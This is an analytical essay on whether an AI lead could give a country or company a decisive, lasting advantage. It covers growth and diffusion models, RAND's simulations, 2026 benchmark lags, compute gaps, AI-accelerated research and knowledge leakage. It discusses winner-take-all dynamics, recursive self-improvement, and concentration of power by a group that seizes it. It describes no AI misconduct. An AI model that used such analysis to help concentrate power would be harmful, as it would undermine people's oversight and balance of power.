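Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked in 2025 whether the leading country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. He reasoned that two economies growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative size, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger one increases its relative lead.

Today a richer country can build more factories, but it cannot build more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, so more output would produce more labor, which would produce still more output. Davidson acknowledged that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. To illustrate what would happen if it did, he used the equation

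Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. In this equation, the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, so they grow at 2 percent and 1 percent a year at first.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
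| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

In year 50 the larger country's output becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so growth would have to slow down at some point.

The smaller country follows the same path 50 years later, reaching an output of 2 in year 50 and of 10 in year 90. The equation has no term for copying, so this case matches Kokotajlo's pair of cars without the wind. Davidson gives a more realistic case of a country whose output is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, it is 14 years ahead. If it keeps that 14-year lead until output doubles every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, with 128 times its rival's output.

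### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade freely grow together, so Davidson thought the size of the trading bloc mattered more than the size of the country. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

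Davidson thought the leader in AI might reach that share, partly because of Britain's gains during the Industrial Revolution, though his figure for Britain depends on counting from 1500. He also noted that the United States and its allies already have more than half. But his rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5 percent, so losing any one member would bring the bloc below half.

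No country is self-sufficient. Chipmaking depends on specialized firms in many countries, and a United States cut off from them would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson imagined that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output and could recover quickly. An economy that doubles every year makes up a threefold loss in about 19 months, and one that doubles every week does so in 11 days. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

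This answer assumes the break hurts both sides equally. A country with 60 percent of world output would drop to 50 percent if its output fell to a third of its former level and everyone else's fell only to half. A supplier such as ASML might also work with the leader's rivals instead, further reducing the leader's advantage.

Members of the winning bloc might hesitate as well. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can join together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thought a shared ideology might reassure them, and that a single country would have a government to prevent such a split.

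### How fast others could copy

Davidson found diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can buy the product and take it apart, train their own AI on the outputs of the leader's AI, or learn from what the leader announces. For example, when OpenAI presented its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing time per question. Davidson thought the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

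Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to spread its technology. American AI might be able to design excellent robots, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the US. An American company could earn a lot by telling German workers how to build the robots with German machines. Those robots could then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that make the US richer, and American companies would lose business to Chinese competitors. American owners might still collect much of the profit, or have their AI refuse to help foreign firms copy the designs.

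Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about the speed of copying. He argued that if one country's AI made progress at 100 times the normal speed, human engineers abroad would still need months or years to figure out how its products worked, and the products would be obsolete by then. Davidson had assumed that the followers would have capable AI too, which would speed up copying about as much as invention. Kokotajlo's argument is much stronger if the followers don't get such AI until years later. Davidson's assumption seems more realistic if several companies sell access to nearly equal systems.

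Davidson concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thought this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also make the effort. He was unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader's share of world output below 90 percent.

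Even with that share, a country would have pulled ahead of the others but would not necessarily dominate them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, objected that the American economy is already about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will on a country with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. A country with most of the world's output might eventually find a way to stop its rivals' missiles, but the growth model doesn't show that it would.

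### Making the gap last

Growth cannot accelerate forever. Once the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do, followers can catch up, however far behind they have fallen. Davidson suggested that the leader might keep its lead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology.

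He was unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of these resources, since others would see the danger and compete for them. But a country that temporarily reached 90 percent could make that share permanent just by taking resources in proportion to its output. Ownership would then maintain the separation after the technological lead ended, much as settlers kept their land after others learned to use the same weapons.

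Davidson also considered whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital, such as machines and buildings, than everyone else. He put the world's stock at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival matched its AI would have to double its capital every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. He expected capital to double only about once a year just after AGI arrived, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later decided that the company would have more time and better AI than this example assumes, which makes success more plausible but still unlikely.

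### RAND's model of three gaps

Davidson's equation leaves out diffusion, whereas RAND's model of decisive economic advantage includes it and asks whether other forces can outweigh it. Tobias Sytsma, a RAND economist, modeled a leader and a follower, each of which might be a country or a bloc. Three gaps between them affect one another:

- x, the gap in technology, or how good each side's AI is
- z, the gap in deployment, or how much AI each side's economy uses
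- h, the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centers and power

The model measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means equality, and a gap of 1 means that the leader has 2.7 times as much. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change each year by

change in x = ax + βz

change in z = ρx + bz − τ(z − h)

change in h = μy + ch.

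The letters a, b and c are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink if nothing else affected it. A negative rate means that the gap shrinks as followers imitate and invest. If a is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years. β is how much the leader's AI improves through wide use, and ρ is how much those improvements increase its use. The term with τ applies only if deployment exceeds what the available hardware can support. In that case, h also replaces z in the first equation, because a country learns only from AI that it can run. The income gap is y, and μ is how much of the extra income goes into hardware.

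If there is enough hardware, the gaps close only if

a + b < 0 and ab > βρ.

Suppose a and b are both −0.2, and both gaps start at 1. If β and ρ are 0.1, each gap loses 0.2 a year to imitation and gains 0.1 from the other gap, so both shrink. If β and ρ are 0.9, each gap loses 0.2 and gains 0.9, so both grow. Followers copy equally well in both cases, but in the second the leader learns from deployment faster than they can copy. RAND calls this a development flywheel.

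A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead. The leader's extra income buys more chips and data centers, which let it use more AI, improve it and earn still more. This loop widens the gap if

βμ > a(c + μ).

With a and c at −0.2, β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gap grows. With β at 0.1 and μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.03. The gap then closes, because a + c + μ is also negative. How quickly ordinary capital such as factories adjusts has much more effect on how fast the gap grows than on whether it grows.

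The model includes deployment separately because inventing a technology is different from using it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions shifted power toward the countries that spread a new technology through their economies, whether or not they had pioneered it. A leading country can therefore widen its lead by spreading the technology through its own economy, though the lead narrows as the technology spreads to rivals. RAND notes that even if a Chinese company such as DeepSeek matches American models, China may lag in deployment and infrastructure.

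### The simulation results

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's extra advantages lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading. A leader that starts out equal to the follower must grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach RAND's threshold of a 100-fold income gap within 20 years.

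| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A head start eight times as long made 100-fold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. In this model, the feedback between the gaps determines whether a lead lasts, while the size of the lead mainly affects how quickly it grows. Many of the widening gaps were modest. In runs where the gap stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

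A 100-fold gap appeared in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them, *a* was positive, meaning that better AI helped the leader improve its AI faster than followers could copy it. RAND treats this as an intelligence explosion. Of the other 82 runs, 80 depended mainly on reinvestment in hardware and two on the development flywheel. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

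RAND also tested policies the follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger policy was to slow the leader's research and its access to hardware, for example by restricting supplies. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12 percent of those with one. Limiting the leader's markets in other countries prevented such a gap in 19 percent and 1 percent of these cases, respectively. Acting early usually worked better because there was a smaller gap to reverse.

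### How the ranges shape the results

Sytsma's choice of range for a was alone enough to make most of the runs diverge, so the share that diverged is not the probability that a real lead would diverge. Sytsma drew values of a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made a positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Because b was always negative, ab cannot exceed βρ when a is positive, and the gap never closes.

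The effect on 100-fold gaps was even larger. In about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, *a* should have been positive, and 78 percent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative *a*, only about 5 percent did. The 5 percent figure is much more relevant to anyone who thinks AI technology will keep spreading to followers faster than the leader can build on it.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. RAND assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speedup would stay with the leader after others had copied what they could. This gives

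0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which RAND rounded down. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If a rival does the same a few months later, much of the difference in speed disappears. The quarter that stays with the leader is the model's most important assumption about diffusion, and RAND chose it for simplicity rather than from evidence.

In the equations, followers also copy at a rate that never improves, however much they could gain by copying. RAND acknowledges that if catch-up became stronger as the gap grew, the gap might become very large but not widen forever. Suppose a technology gap would grow by 10 percent a year, but each unit of the gap reduces that rate by 2 percentage points. The gap stops growing at 5 units, when the leader's technology is 148 times as good. If each unit reduces the rate by 10 points, the gap stops growing at 1 unit,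 when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good.

The model's other assumptions matter less for diffusion but limit what can be concluded from the results. The model assumes that AI can replace human labor in every task, although RAND found that relaxing this assumption would not necessarily prevent divergence. It also assumes that the two sides have no allies and do not trade goods, and that their AI never escapes human control. It measures income, not military power. RAND writes in its introduction that falling behind becomes "essentially permanent", but writes in its conclusion that such an advantage need not last forever, because the conditions behind it can change.

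### Catching a leader that stops

A lead can stay the same in months while the gap in ability widens. In the scenario in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It covers the first half of that distance in 15 months and the second half in three. A rival three months behind on the same path would be only halfway when the leader finished. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely for this reason.

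The follower may not have to take the same path, though. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Whitfill imagines that OpenAI uses each of its models to build the next, up to GPT-8. If OpenAI then sells access to GPT-8, a competitor could use it to build GPT-9 without paying to develop the earlier models. OpenAI might keep its best model private or try to ban competitors from using it this way, but Whitfill doubts anyone has shown how such a ban would work.

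Gan's model shows how much a follower can depend on the leader. The follower's progress each month is

its own research + 0.106 × the gap in capability.

Gan estimated how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, or copying the leader, using a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group. In that scenario, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. On a scale where the whole 18-month takeoff covers a distance of 1, the follower starts 0.058 behind. At that gap, it gains about 0.0062 a month from the leader and 0.0014 from its own research, so 81 percent of its progress comes from diffusion. At a constant pace it would catch up with a stopped leader in less than eight months, but it takes 12 because it has less to copy as the gap closes. The 81 percent is derived from the scenario and is not a measurement of any real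 company or country.

Computing power matters more once the leader runs out of ideas. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. If both sides agreed to stop developing more capable AI, their computing power would still keep growing. After two years, a follower that broke the agreement could close the same gap in 5.7 months.

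## How large leads in AI are in 2026 and how fast they close

Gan, Sytsma and Kokotajlo all had to assume how far ahead the leader was. AI companies seldom reveal how many useful ideas they have that their rivals lack, so outsiders mostly estimate leads from released models' benchmark scores. By this measure, leads in 2026 are only months long.

### How to calculate a lag

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. To find how far behind a new model is, a researcher can look up when a leading model first did as well:

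lag = follower's release date − date when a leading model first scored as high.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) applied this formula to a similar index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, a score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. A follower can therefore be only a few months behind an older model and still score well below the best one.

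Companies release models at intervals, which adds uncertainty to estimates of how far behind a follower is. Suppose a leader releases a model with 150 points in January and one with 158 in July, and a follower reaches 154 in September. The follower is two months behind if we compare it with the July model and eight months behind if we compare it with the January one. If the leader improved steadily between releases, it passed 154 in April, so the follower is five months behind. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this last method, which fits smooth lines to the scores.

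### The gaps between released models

| Leader | Follower | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best American models | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average | Since 2023 |
| Best closed models | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average | Early 2026 |
| Best closed models, in hacking | Best open-weight models | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Anthropic's best public model | OpenAI's best public model | About 2 months | November 2026 |
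| Anthropic's best internal model | Anthropic's best public model | About 2 to 4 months | November 2026 |

The last two lags are rough calculations from scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had reached 177.4 in September, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 176.4 in November. The true gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models with the best settings it had and OpenAI's with the settings that customers get. OpenAI led in the spring of 2025, when its o3 had 149 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 140.5.

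The American lead over China has lasted longer. According to Epoch AI, every model that has set a new ECI record since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models were between 4 and 14 months behind. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the four-month lag for open-weight models implies that China was no more than about four months behind in early 2026.

Caixin Global (2026) described the performance gap as largely closed after Stanford University's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. How much time that gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising. It is almost a year's progress if scores rise by 3 percent a year, but less than a month's if they rise by 3 percent a month.

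Open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind closed ones. Epoch AI measured a gap of 4 months and 8 points in the first part of 2026, up from 3 months and about 7 points earlier. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The measured lag of 4 months may be shorter because the leaders had recently improved faster than usual, or because scores jump when new models are released instead of rising steadily.

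The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In hacking, it reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that measure. The UK's AI Security Institute had put the hacking gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

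### Unreleased models

These comparisons between companies and countries leave out unreleased models. In September 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8 points, higher than the 179.4 of Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model in November. By November it had an internal model that scored 186.3. Its public models had gained 9.5 points since June, or 1.9 a month. At that pace, they would take nearly four months to match the internal model.

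A rival's true lag can be longer than the gap between release dates, because a company may use a model internally before releasing it, and outsiders usually don't know for how long. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches an American one released seven months earlier. If the American company had already used an equally good model internally for two months before its release, the Chinese company is nine months behind. If the Chinese company also held its own model back for two months, the lag is still seven months.

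*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the matter who said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. The article also reports that staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and that an unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on for more than 150 years.

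Companies also use withheld models in their own work. In August, Anthropic described a model it called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and producing data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model internal stops rivals from distilling it, but the company gives up the income from selling access.

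Anthropic and OpenAI recently published the pretraining losses of some internal models, but these figures don't show which company is ahead. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's best unreleased model has a loss of 0.732 and Anthropic's has 0.225, but the companies tested them on different text. The loss also doesn't measure what a model learns later by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet o1 scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index.

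### Computing power and export controls

The gap between the United States and China is much larger in computing power than in model quality. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Its chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, but American companies are expanding too.

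China has plenty of electricity but not enough advanced chips. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory to use as Huawei does in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is expected to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives the gap in total output:

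2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220 times

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times.

Huawei would therefore close more than half of the gap in two years but still produce only about 1 percent as much as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The American lead in chips depends partly on export controls, and would shrink quickly if the government lifted them. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls. It estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does calculations about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal about 37 sites like Huawei's.

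### What it means that algorithms drive progress

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, have produced most of the recent gains in AI. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The importance of algorithms partly explains why China is only months behind in models despite being so far behind in chips.

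A rough calculation shows how little hardware that requires. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about 40 percent of the maximum. If Huawei's site did equally well, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds,

or 36 days. Huawei's chips are harder to train on, so the real figure would be higher, but a shortage of chips does not by itself prevent a run of this size. A Chinese company with Anthropic's methods and data could probably train a comparable model. What it lacks is the methods.

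Ideas are usually easier to copy than factories, so a lead in algorithms should be easier to lose than a lead in chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this could undermine some proposed treaties, which would slow the spread of AI by monitoring large data centers and may fail if a small one is enough. A commenter replied that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the best ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

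Computing power also matters for finding the algorithms. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because a company needs it to run experiments, generate data and train models by trial and error. A follower with few chips may be able to use an algorithm that it could not have discovered.

Some discoveries are also less useful to a follower with few chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company that could afford only the small run would gain little by stealing the idea, and might not notice that it was good.

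### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader could also pull away if its own models made its researchers faster. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether this was happening. They estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

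The estimate depends on METR's calculation choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and falls to 1.4 when models from all companies are included. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, unlike much real research.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. But according to Lorica, it thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025, and it lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

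Faster research widens a lead only if rivals do not speed up as much. If Anthropic works 1.9 times as fast as before and a rival's pace does not change, Anthropic gains almost 11 months of progress, measured at the old pace, on the rival every year. If both speed up equally, a four-month lag remains four months, though it now represents nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. METR studied only Anthropic, but OpenAI's scores suggest that OpenAI has roughly kept up.

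### How knowledge gets out

AI companies used to publish most of their methods, and outsiders still publish many. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much anyone could gain from public work alone by training small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, or about 44 times together if the two gains multiply. They used small models and easy tests, so the figure may not hold for the largest models. But a follower that only read papers and downloaded data would still have made a lot of progress.

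The leading companies now share less information. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the assessment, Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on social media that companies usually keep even how much computing power they use secret, and acknowledged that revealing Anthropic's figure would help its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

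People who change jobs take what they know with them. Kaplan and McCandlish worked on OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describes how models improve with size, data and computing power. The next year they helped found Anthropic, now OpenAI's closest rival. California, where both companies have their headquarters, does not let employers stop staff from joining a competitor, so workers there face no legal barrier like the one Samuel Slater evaded when he left Britain. Moves from American to Chinese companies are less common, which may be one reason Chinese companies lag by longer than OpenAI does.

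Theft is the quickest way to close a lead. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents containing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers while he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A stolen copy of a model's parameters would be much more useful than such documents, because the thief would have a working model and need only enough chips to run it. By comparison, someone who takes apart a jet engine still can't make one. But copying the parameters wouldn't teach the thief how to train the next model.

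Companies that release open-weight models give the parameters away. Some American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. Such models limit how much American AI companies can profit from a lead, because customers who can get slightly older capabilities almost free will pay only for the improvements made since.

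A leader can also give up part of its lead by slowing down. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next major model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety, according to 机器之心. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month lead that closed models have over open-weight ones.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

Even when nothing leaks, two groups with similar models may make similar discoveries. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards meant to resist quantum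 computers.

Human cryptographers had missed these weaknesses for years, and then two companies found some within months of each other. We would expect this if the discoveries depended mostly on how good the models were, rather than on one team's special insight. But the companies have not revealed whether they found the same weaknesses, so the two cases may be less alike than they sound. Each company may also have been looking because it expected the other to.

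If finding a weakness depends on a model's ability, the length of a lead gives a rough date for the next discovery. Suppose one of the companies found a weakness in September 2026, and a Chinese laboratory is nine months behind, counting unreleased models. The laboratory would have a good enough model in June 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, so they would finish just in time, but many other organizations will take longer.

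Withholding the methods may not delay rivals for that long. They now know that such weaknesses exist and that an AI can find them, much as the first atomic explosion proved that a bomb was possible. But they do not know which algorithms to attack, because the companies named none. The joint statement notes that American laboratories are not the only ones, and endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

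Even a short lead could matter a great deal. Someone who could break a widely used code for six months could copy secrets that would stay valuable for decades. The advantage would end when everyone changed codes, but the secrets already copied would remain exposed.

### Whether a few months are enough

By historical standards, leads of two to nine months are very small. The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. Countries took an average of about four decades to adopt the technologies in Comin and Mestieri's study, and China has spent decades trying to match Western jet engines. AI's followers have a strong motive to copy and access to published research and the leaders' products. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite having only a small fraction of the chips, which makes AI look like one of the easier technologies to copy.

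The opposing view is that a month of AI progress may soon matter much more than a month did in any earlier race. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from METR's assessment that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help, and he sees no obvious obstacle. He admits that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. If he is right, the first company to build such an AI might make more progress in the few months before rivals catch up than it had in the previous several years.

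Kokotajlo once thought that a 30-year lead would have been enough to dominate the world in the industrial era. For a seven-month lead to contain as much progress, progress would have to be about 50 times as fast. METR measured only a doubling in the rate of progress, and only in test scores. Weapons, factories and everything else that power depends on would also have to advance that fast, even though people still have to build and test things in those areas. The leader's progress would also have to stay private, but OpenAI and Anthropic are now so close that whichever one automates its research first may have only a couple of months before the other does too.
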